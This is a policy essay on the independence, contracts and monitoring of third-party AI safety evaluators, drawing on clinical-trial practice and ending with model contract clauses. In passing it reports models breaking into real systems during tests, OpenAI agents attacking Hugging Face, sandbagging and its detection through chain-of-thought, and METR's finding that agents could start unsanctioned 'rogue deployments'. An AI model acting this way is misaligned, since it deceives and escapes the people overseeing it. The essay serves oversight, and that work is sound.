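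METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing and, since nobody was paying, nothing naturally limited spending. In May it came under a longer attack. Around the same time, it accidentally exposed unpublished data, including some from sensitive models, through its public transcript viewer. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

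All of this comes from a post that METR (2026) published on 31 August. The post is a good model of disclosure because it explains why METR missed the theft and what METR changed afterwards, such as adding spending alerts and separating public applications from internal systems. In a footnote, METR also admits that it took the faulty viewer offline and put it back a few days later without spotting the bug. The post appeared five months after the theft, and METR changed some wording after showing it to AI companies. Still, a sponsor who reads it knows what to ask next, starting with which keys still have no spending alert.

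Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations, was less forthcoming about a more serious failure. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that gave the machines running Claude internet access, although the models were told they had none. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Irregular was still investigating and may have had legal reasons for not answering, but a prospective client would need an answer before signing.

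Sponsors and evaluators can do a simple check similar to a clinical site visit. Before the first evaluation, the evaluator can try to reach an outside address from the test machine while the sponsor's engineer watches, and repeat the attempt after every change to the set-up. Neither side should rely on instructions to the model to block outside access.

### Ties that a sponsor can check

Undisclosed ties to OpenAI damaged trust in FrontierMath, a well-known AI test made up of very hard mathematics problems, which the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but its agreement with Epoch barred the institute from disclosing this. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch acknowledged the funding at about that time, but the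 arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, and it surprised some mathematicians who had contributed problems. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but people had been judging its record score without knowing that it had funded the test.

Ownership and payment are documented, since investors announce their stakes and contracts show who pays whom and on what terms. Payment is a reasonable cause for suspicion. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

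Computing credits are easier to overlook because no money changes hands. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use) for METR's autumn assessment of the company. The March theft suggests how large such gifts can be. Few nonprofits could test models on this scale without free credits, so the practical course is to disclose the credits' value and whether the evaluator can use them for anything else.

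Donors' shareholdings are harder to trace. Private companies rarely publish full lists of their shareholders, and a charity that funds an evaluator may get its money from someone with a large stake in an AI company. The evaluator can ask its donors what they own, but outsiders mostly can't. Other bodies that assess AI companies can have the same problem. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a United Nations AI panel had close ties to people who had financed the companies it assessed.

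CVs show where an evaluator's staff have worked, but may not show whether any of them are discussing a job with the developer being evaluated. A developer that commissions an evaluation can check this before work starts by comparing the evaluator's team with its own list of job candidates. Finding out about family and social ties depends on people declaring them. Almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back, but whoever commissions the evaluation can at least ask how much of the evaluator's income, or of its access to unreleased models, depends on one developer.

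Developers have their own reasons to check for only some of these ties. A developer will want to know if a rival part-owns the evaluator that will see its secrets, but it has much less reason to object to an evaluator who would like to work for it. That second tie mainly worries regulators and the public, who take no part in the hiring and need a published standard to hold both the developer and the evaluator to.

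### What AEF-1 requires

The closest thing to such a standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so evaluators wrote the standard that applies to them. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters.

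Four parts of AEF-1 bear most directly on independence:

- Under section 2.2, the "system provider", meaning the developer, must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- Section 2.4(3) extends disclosure to equity, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
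- Section 2.4(5) and the accompanying checklist ask whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

A developer therefore may not control the evaluator, while the conflicts under section 2.4 call for disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets stricter conditions for embedded evaluators. No frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment or other reward should depend on the findings. The letter appeared on the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, so it seems plainly to fail the condition about other business.

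### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies collective behaviour, has written the most detailed criticism of the Forum. In November, he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators, while staff move freely among all three. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. In December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he criticised AEF-1 for running to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and listed its loopholes.

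In Bak-Coleman's best example, one of METR's evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the autumn assessment of the company, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. His point is that this answer was accurate, because the question covers only current work. But as evidence of the talks, he links to the disclosures in METR's own report. METR evidently did what the general clause in section 2.4 requires, even though the specific question didn't prompt it. The loophole is in the checklist more than in the standard, and an evaluator less candid than METR could use it.

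Disclosure also seems too weak a remedy here. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work on the assessment amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, so one evaluator may have been a large part of the team. It isn't obvious which way the job talks would have pushed the result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which might alarm a regulator and please an investor. American accounting rules require an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell the audit firm and leave the audit until the matter is settled.

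Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. Journals would normally expect authors to declare such recent work. Many medical journals use the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which covers the past 36 months. *JAMA* uses the same period, and *PNAS* uses 48 months. Both researchers' work for OpenAI would probably fall within either period.

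A longer look-back would still not cover the job talks. Nature's journals address this by asking authors to declare jobs they expect to take as well as jobs they hold. The FDA requires doctors who run trials to report relevant changes in their financial interests for a year after the study ends. AEF-1 could add a three-year look-back and a question about future work in two sentences.

Bak-Coleman is also right that section 2.2 would not stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He acknowledges that Anthropic may no longer hold the stake and that nothing public shows it has any control over Goodfire. He cites the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, where a panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.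 The Forum's September letter largely closes this gap for embedded evaluators because it bans ownership or governance by any frontier company, but it is unclear whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

Bak-Coleman's objection about families is weaker. AEF-1 deals with direct equity held by a spouse or equivalent and by dependants, so he objects that an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the developer could pass the check. The FDA's disclosure rule for trial doctors covers much the same relatives, namely spouses and dependent children. A sibling's large stake is a real conflict of interest, but medicine's written rules don't reliably cover it either.

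Bak-Coleman makes two further objections: AEF-1 cannot deal with the promise of future access, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. No disclosure form could remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. The Forum's letter comes closer to a remedy by calling for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. On donors, Bak-Coleman uses METR's own test against it, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many people probably would if a major donor had a fortune in Anthropic shares. That is a good reason to publish donors' stakes, although his map of connections does not show that any donor changed a finding.

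### How independent can an evaluator be?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In September, Gyges objected that METR lacked the staff for such a role, and also criticised its social ties and revocable authority. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw altogether.

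The objection about staffing seems sound. Two and a half people can produce a useful study of one question from about fifteen interviews, but they can't supervise a company. The accounting comparison is harder to apply because an accountant who has dated the client's finance director is easy to replace. Far fewer people know how to test the most capable models, and many of them learned it at the companies they now evaluate. Banning everyone who has worked at a company or has friends there might leave an independent team that knows little about where to look for problems.

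METR also avoids the most direct conflict of interest by taking no payment from developers, and much of what its critics know about its other ties comes from METR itself. The practical argument for requiring disclosure rather than banning such ties is that people have a reason to hide a friendship if admitting it would disqualify the evaluator.

However, disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers' estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins differs greatly from a professional evaluation, but the result is a reason not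 to assume that disclosure resolves a conflict. Where replacing one person is easy, as with the METR evaluator in job talks, recusal is better.

An evaluator without troubling ties can still lose independence through its contract. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary of its unpaid evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, but that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

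The European Union may eventually set firmer rules. Its AI Office has to judge whether developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, and external evaluations form part of the evidence. On 15 July 2026 the office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in both the subject and the testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence, and the office says its views may still change. If the office combines all the criteria into one score, it should also set a minimum for independence, because otherwise a very skilled evaluator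 could pass while under a developer's control.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a neutral body to accredit and fund evaluators, but developers currently choose their own evaluators.

### A checklist for ties

Sponsors can use the table below until a more official standard exists. It combines the Forum's letter with the journals' three-year look-back and the FDA's year of follow-up. The 12-month recusal for former employees is a compromise because experts are scarce, and a larger field could require a longer one. Under these rules, Anthropic could still hire Accenture as a contractor but shouldn't call it independent. METR could assess Anthropic if the person in job talks took no part.

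| Tie | Disqualify the organisation | Remove the person from the study | Disclose and proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The developer or a competitor controls the evaluator or appoints its directors | The person, or a spouse, partner or dependant, holds shares in the developer or a competitor | A competitor holds a minority stake with no say in the work |
| Payment | Any payment or reward depends on the findings | The person's own bonus depends on winning more work from the developer | The developer pays a fixed fee agreed in advance |
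| Other business | The evaluator has significant other business with the developer | The person also sells to the developer or manages its account | Other business is minor |
| Computing credits | The developer can withdraw credits the evaluator needs for other work if it dislikes the result | The developer gives the person credits for private use | The developer supplies credits for the study; state their value |
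| Donors | A donor with a large stake in the developer can influence findings or staffing | The person's salary depends on such a donor's approval | A donor holds a stake but has no say in the work |
| Past jobs | The evaluator's head still works for the developer | The person worked for the developer in the past 12 months, or ever worked on the system under test | The person worked for the developer or a competitor in the past three years |
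| Future jobs | The evaluator's head has accepted a job with the developer | The person is discussing a job with the developer | The person joins the developer within a year of the report |
| Family and friends | The evaluator's head is the spouse or partner of a senior executive at the developer | A close relative, partner or housemate works on the system or helps to lead the developer | Staff have friends at the developer or share offices with its employees |
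| Future invitations | The developer has made the next invitation depend on a favourable result | The developer has promised the person a role in the next study if this one goes well | The evaluator hopes to return; state how much of its income or access depends on the developer |

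## Contract terms on access, records, redaction and publication

A drug company writes its contract with a CRO mainly to protect itself from bad work. An AI evaluator's contract also has to protect the evaluator from the developer, because regulators and the public may rely on findings that the developer would rather keep quiet. Clinical contracts are a good model for terms on tasks, records and audits, but medicine's history on the freedom to publish is mixed.

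### What a sponsor and a CRO put in writing

The main part of a CRO contract is a list of who does what. Under US drug regulations, the sponsor keeps any duty that the written agreement does not transfer to the CRO, so these lists get very detailed, down to who reads a laboratory result that arrives on a Saturday. A similar list might have prevented an accident in AI evaluation. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for Claude's internet access during tests. Such a misunderstanding is less likely when the contract names the person who blocks the connection and the person who checks that it is blocked.

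An AI contract also has to specify what question the evaluator will answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the work around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions and limits stated. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It is much easier to hold both sides to a claim like this than to a promise to "assess alignment". But a developer is unlikely to make a claim about what worries it most, so the evaluator should be able to add claims of its own.

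CRO contracts usually require the sponsor's consent before the CRO subcontracts any work. AI evaluators subcontract in less obvious ways, such as renting cloud servers, paying people to attempt the same tasks as the model, and using other AI models to grade transcripts. If the grading model belongs to a competitor of the developer, the evaluator may be sending that competitor an unreleased model's output. A list of approved tools in the contract would prevent this.

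European law requires sponsors to keep a trial's master file for at least 25 years. An AI evaluation probably needs less, but the records should outlast any decision based on them. Who holds the records also matters. In some tests OpenAI has offered evaluators "zero-data retention", under which it keeps no copy of their exchanges with the model. This prevents the developer from training on secret test questions, but it leaves the evaluator with the only record. Embedded evaluators have the opposite problem, because the logs are stored on the developer's machines and the evaluators may lose access when their work there ends. Keeping a sealed copy with a third party would solve both problems.

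Audit rights need more adjustment. A drug company can go through a CRO's files without spoiling the next trial, but a developer that searches an evaluator's files might learn the test questions for its next model. To prevent this, an outside auditor could examine the records and report only the conclusions. The evaluator also needs the right to confirm that the model it received is the one the developer described, a right CROs rarely think about. The developer can give the evaluator a fixed identifier for the model and its safeguards, just as drug sponsors document each batch they ship.

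Clinical contracts set deadlines for reporting problems, often 24 hours for a serious side effect. Their provisions for a sponsor that ignores the report are weaker. PPD told Aventis what it had found in Alabama, and its contract gave it no other channel for raising the problem. An AI evaluation contract should name someone outside the developer's project team, and ideally outside the developer, to whom the evaluator can take an unresolved concern.

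### Who decides what the public reads

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so on a literal reading an evaluator needed permission even to describe those terms. Most confidentiality obligations lapsed after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and payment never depended on the results. OpenAI described its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit refusals to those grounds. Several evaluators did publish.

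Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions under a contract with Synthroid's maker that barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She found the products equivalent. In January 1995 the company used the clause to stop her paper shortly before the medical journal *JAMA* was due to print it, and the paper did not appear until 1997. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with publication.

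AI developers loosened their terms during 2026, though unevenly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. In its next review, published sixteen days later, METR described a narrower right, to redact non-public information. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

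Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles also call for giving developers time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, a developer could hold back a report for as long as it says it is still working on the fix.

A developer's comments can also change a report for good reasons, such as correcting a factual error. METR (2026) found a good way to show such changes when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. In the original review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence. It said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic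 had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If IBT had published its reports on PCBs this way, readers would have seen that "slightly tumorigenic" was changed to "does not appear to be carcinogenic".

### The embedded agreements of 2026

The table compares five arrangements. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce, Apollo Research and OpenAI, and from announcements that Mowshowitz quotes. The Anthropic terms come from METR, Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and concern METR's assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. A cooling-off period is usually a wait before someone may move between an evaluator and a developer. A dash marks a term that the table leaves open.

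| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six | Interpretability researchers | – | Members of its own team, on site |
| Access | Data on training, computing and benchmarks; staff surveys; about 15 interviews | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Internal workings of models | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents |
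| Payment | None; free tokens | – | – | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing |
| Staff approval | – | – | – | – | OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may say so | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | – | – | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |
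| Publication | Public report | Two public reports | Findings as the work progresses; main readers are OpenAI's researchers | – | Transluce controls the text; nothing on internal-only models |
| Dispute route | – | OpenAI's common protocols | OpenAI's common protocols | OpenAI's common protocols | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's safety committee, or directly to the committee |
| Cooling-off period | – | OpenAI's protocols provide for one | OpenAI's protocols provide for one | OpenAI's protocols provide for one | OpenAI's protocols provide for one |

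Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Every evaluator should copy this term. The staff approval clause is more worrying. It lets OpenAI screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds, but a developer could also use such a clause to keep out a known critic. Requiring a written reason for each refusal would make that harder.

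The pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly. Six weeks of work in December and January can't cover a model that OpenAI starts training in February. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

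These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators can read Slack, the employees' messaging tool. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

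OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that evaluators get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, and evaluators may see models that many employees never use. But most of the advantage of being an employee comes from overhearing things, and an evaluator who has to request each document can only ask for what it already suspects exists. Mowshowitz's view seems fair that the pilots plausibly meet OpenAI's White House Accord commitment to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but not Altman's pledge.

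Anthropic also used the phrase "employee-like access" when it announced its arrangement with METR in October. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models for its assessment. METR did most of that work before the announcement, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. Still, the phrase is too vague for a contract, which should list the systems the evaluator can access.

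### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the safeguards may have blocked an answer or the prompts may have been poor. To separate these explanations, OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biology testers versions of a model with and without safeguards. If both versions fail, the evaluator can at least rule out the safeguards as the cause.

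Some evaluators can also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse because it detects a test. But a model may sandbag without revealing it in its reasoning, so finding no sign of it there is only moderate evidence that the model tried its best. White-box access also lets evaluators examine the model's internal computations, which Goodfire studies. These could in principle reveal things the model never writes down, but they are still difficult to interpret.

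Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Evaluators need intermediate versions of the model and the training records to check whether training rewarded deception. To check whether anyone would have noticed the deception, they need to see the company's monitoring, including which internal uses it does not cover.

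Evaluators should state what access they used to reach each conclusion, because having access doesn't mean they used it. A team could have a desk at OpenAI for four months and run very few tests. A finding of no sandbagging is weak evidence if the team saw only the model's answers, but stronger if it read the raw reasoning from several thousand attempts.

Published results can also cover less than the evaluator tested. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish those results. The Foundation board's safety committee will see them, while the public will see results only for released models. That limit is awkward if some of the worst risks come from internal use.

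### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of how much redaction an evaluation can survive. The question was whether AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which included measures of each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

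METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

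Including other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the report, but readers cannot check it. From the public evidence alone, a careful reader could believe either that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its pace.

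The redactions may conceal a stronger argument, or just a longer and messier one. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that a stronger case exists. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it.

Through METR's access, the public learned of uncertainty that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August risk report. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly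 two" would have been more informative. Because the public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, checking it against that estimate would have found no error.

### Secrecy and the right to disclose it

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. That is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because METR was assessing the danger of rapid acceleration. A detailed public account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help others do the same. Anthropic has also argued that some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors.

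A developer could justify almost any redaction by saying that the passage would help a competitor, and it benefits from the redactions it decides on. Details of a training method clearly deserve protection, but it is harder to see why every finding about bottlenecks would help a competitor. A contract could require the developer to try a milder change, such as replacing an exact figure with a range, before removing a passage.

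Drug companies also redact the clinical reports that European regulators publish, but the regulator has read the full version and decides whether to approve the drug. No public authority does this for METR's report. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone outside the company and its evaluator read the full evidence.

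In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises the deeper objection that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The science of how AI might escape human control is too young, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. A financial auditor can sign a one-page opinion without publishing the client's ledgers because the profession has agreed on what correct accounts look like. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so their verdicts can't replace the evidence.

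METR's right to disclose the redactions partly offsets the harm they do. METR stated in its October review that Anthropic had redacted nothing, and in its November assessment that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Without those statements, readers might have thought the two reports were equally well supported. Disclosure also exposes Anthropic to bad publicity when it redacts heavily, as when both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa put the redactions in their headlines. However, readers who know that evidence is missing still can't check it or tell whether it would make the finding more or less alarming.

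The right also depends on how willing the evaluator is to use it, which METR discusses unusually frankly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very robust.

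The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week ahead, and METR made minor edits after their comments. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it allowed some supporting details to be removed without a note. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in order to preserve working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each decision sounds reasonable, but together they would tend to make a report slightly more favorable to the companies, in places a reader could not identify.

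METR also let any company leave the pilot silently before the company approved the use of its information. An evaluator may need to offer this to get anyone to take part the first time. Offering it permanently would be dangerous, because companies with bad results would have the most reason to leave, and the published reports would then describe only the others. Medicine had this problem when sponsors didn't publish unfavourable trials. Journals and regulators responded by requiring sponsors to register trials publicly before enrolling patients, so that a missing result is at least noticeable. Apollo's and Transluce's announcements work in much the same way, since people will ask why if Transluce publishes no report in 2027.

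### Employees who can talk to evaluators

Employees know things that a company may not write down, such as which test everyone distrusts and which alarm people have learned to ignore. At OpenAI, however, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This makes some sense because employees can be wrong, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo may disclose any refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which again discourages silence but doesn't supply the missing fact.

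Employees also have to believe that talking is safe. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. But an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list can't raise a worry with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance with that employee. The people an evaluator most needs to hear from, those who think a manager is ignoring a problem, may well say nothing.

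A developer has secrets to protect, so it can't let employees share whatever they like with outsiders. But it can adopt a rule that anything an employee tells the evaluator through an agreed channel counts as authorised. The evaluator, which has signed its own confidentiality agreement, is then responsible for keeping that information secret.

### Model clauses

The clauses below suit a developer that commissions an evaluation of its own model. If a government body sponsors the evaluation, the developer has to sign too, because only the developer can grant access to the model and its staff. The time limits are suggestions.

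1. The evaluator will test the safety claims in the annex and may add claims of its own.
2. The annex names one responsible party for each task, including isolating the test machines from the internet. The developer keeps any task that the annex omits.
3. The developer will identify the exact model and safeguards it supplies, and will report any change within one working day.
4. The annex lists the systems, documents and teams open to the evaluator. The developer will answer further requests within three working days, and the evaluator may publish each request and its outcome.
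5. The developer may reject a member of the evaluator's staff only for security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest, and must give the reason in writing.
6. The evaluator will use only the subcontractors, cloud services and AI graders in the annex unless the developer agrees to others.
7. The evaluator will keep every transcript, including those of failed and discarded attempts, for five years. If transcripts cannot leave the developer's premises, the developer will deposit a sealed copy with a third party that both sides accept.
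8. An outside auditor may examine these records but will not show unpublished test questions to the developer.
9. Each side will report a security breach to the other within 24 hours. The evaluator may take an unresolved safety concern to the developer's board or to the public authority that the annex names.
10. The developer will pay a fixed fee, or none, whatever the findings. If it ends the work early, it will still pay the full fee.
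11. The developer may redact trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. It will give a written reason for each redaction and will first consider a less precise wording. It may not redact a finding because the finding is unfavourable.
12. The evaluator may state, without the developer's approval, how much the developer redacted, on what subjects, and how this affects the conclusions.
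13. The developer has 30 days to comment on the report and to fix urgent problems. The evaluator will then publish it, with a list of the changes it made in response to comments.
14. Any employee may speak privately to the evaluator through the agreed channel. The developer will not punish anyone for doing so, and the evaluator will not reveal who spoke.
15. Both sides will announce the evaluation before it begins. If either side ends it early, the evaluator may say which side did so and when.

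## Deciding which parts of an evaluation to check most closely

A contract may entitle the sponsor to every transcript, but somebody still has to decide which ones to read and what to look for. Drug companies long avoided that decision by checking everything. Their monitors visited hospitals and compared every reported value, from date of death to height, with the patient's chart. This was expensive and did little to improve data quality, according to *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*. Regulators now recommend risk-based monitoring, which concentrates checks on the critical-to-quality factors. These are the features of a study whose failure would make its conclusion unreliable or harm someone.

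### How regulators came to recommend fewer checks

Many sponsors checked everything because they thought the FDA wanted them to. The agency corrected this belief in August 2013, when its guidance *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* advised sponsors to identify the most important data and procedures and plan their monitoring around those. It also encouraged central monitoring, in which staff remotely review the data from all the hospitals for problems. ICH adopted a similar approach in November 2016, in an addendum to its Good Clinical Practice guideline.

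In a set of questions and answers added in April 2023, the FDA said that sponsors should monitor more than the risks that are both important and likely, because an unlikely failure can still do serious damage.

E6(R3) starts earlier, with the design of the trial. According to ACRP's comparison of the two versions, sponsors should identify the critical factors while planning the trial and avoid unnecessary procedures and data collection. If a trial doesn't need patients' heights, for example, leaving them out also saves the work of checking them.

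### From a list of risks to a monitoring plan

HASTA, a German surgical trial, had a typical risk-based plan. It compared hand sewing with stapling for closing a temporary opening in the bowel, and its main outcome was how many patients had a blocked bowel within 30 days. According to the trial's published design, *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, monitors at half of the hospitals verified only consent, eligibility, the treatment given, the outcomes and any serious adverse events. Unlike errors in most other patient data, an error in one of these could change the trial's result or hide an injury.

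A sponsor can arrive at such a plan in five steps:

1. Write down the decision that the study will inform, then list whatever could make that decision wrong or get someone hurt.
2. For each item on the list, judge how likely it is to fail, how much harm the failure would do and how easily people would notice it in the normal course of work.
3. Change the study to remove risks where possible. An outcome that two doctors would record differently needs a clearer definition more than it needs a monitor.
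4. Give each remaining risk a check, a person to do it and a date.
5. Decide in advance which findings will lead to a closer look, and revise the plan as findings come in.

Some sponsors score the three judgments in step 2 from 1 to 3 and multiply them. A rare failure (1) that would ruin the study (3) and go unnoticed (3) gets 9, while a common but trivial and obvious one gets 3. Scores help to rank a long list, but they are subjective, and a 1 for likelihood can put a potential disaster at the bottom of the list.

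### What the randomised studies found

The ADAMON study tested lighter monitoring by randomly assigning 213 hospital sites from 11 academic trials to one of two approaches (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). At 104 sites, monitors compared all the data for every patient with the source records. At the other 109, monitoring depended on risk. In trials of intermediate risk, a monitor visited after the first patient or two and judged whether the site had noticeable problems. Sites with problems generally had at least three visits a year, and monitors checked key data for at least half of their patients. The other sites had about one visit a year, and monitors checked key data for at least a fifth of their patients. In low-risk trials, each site had a single visit.

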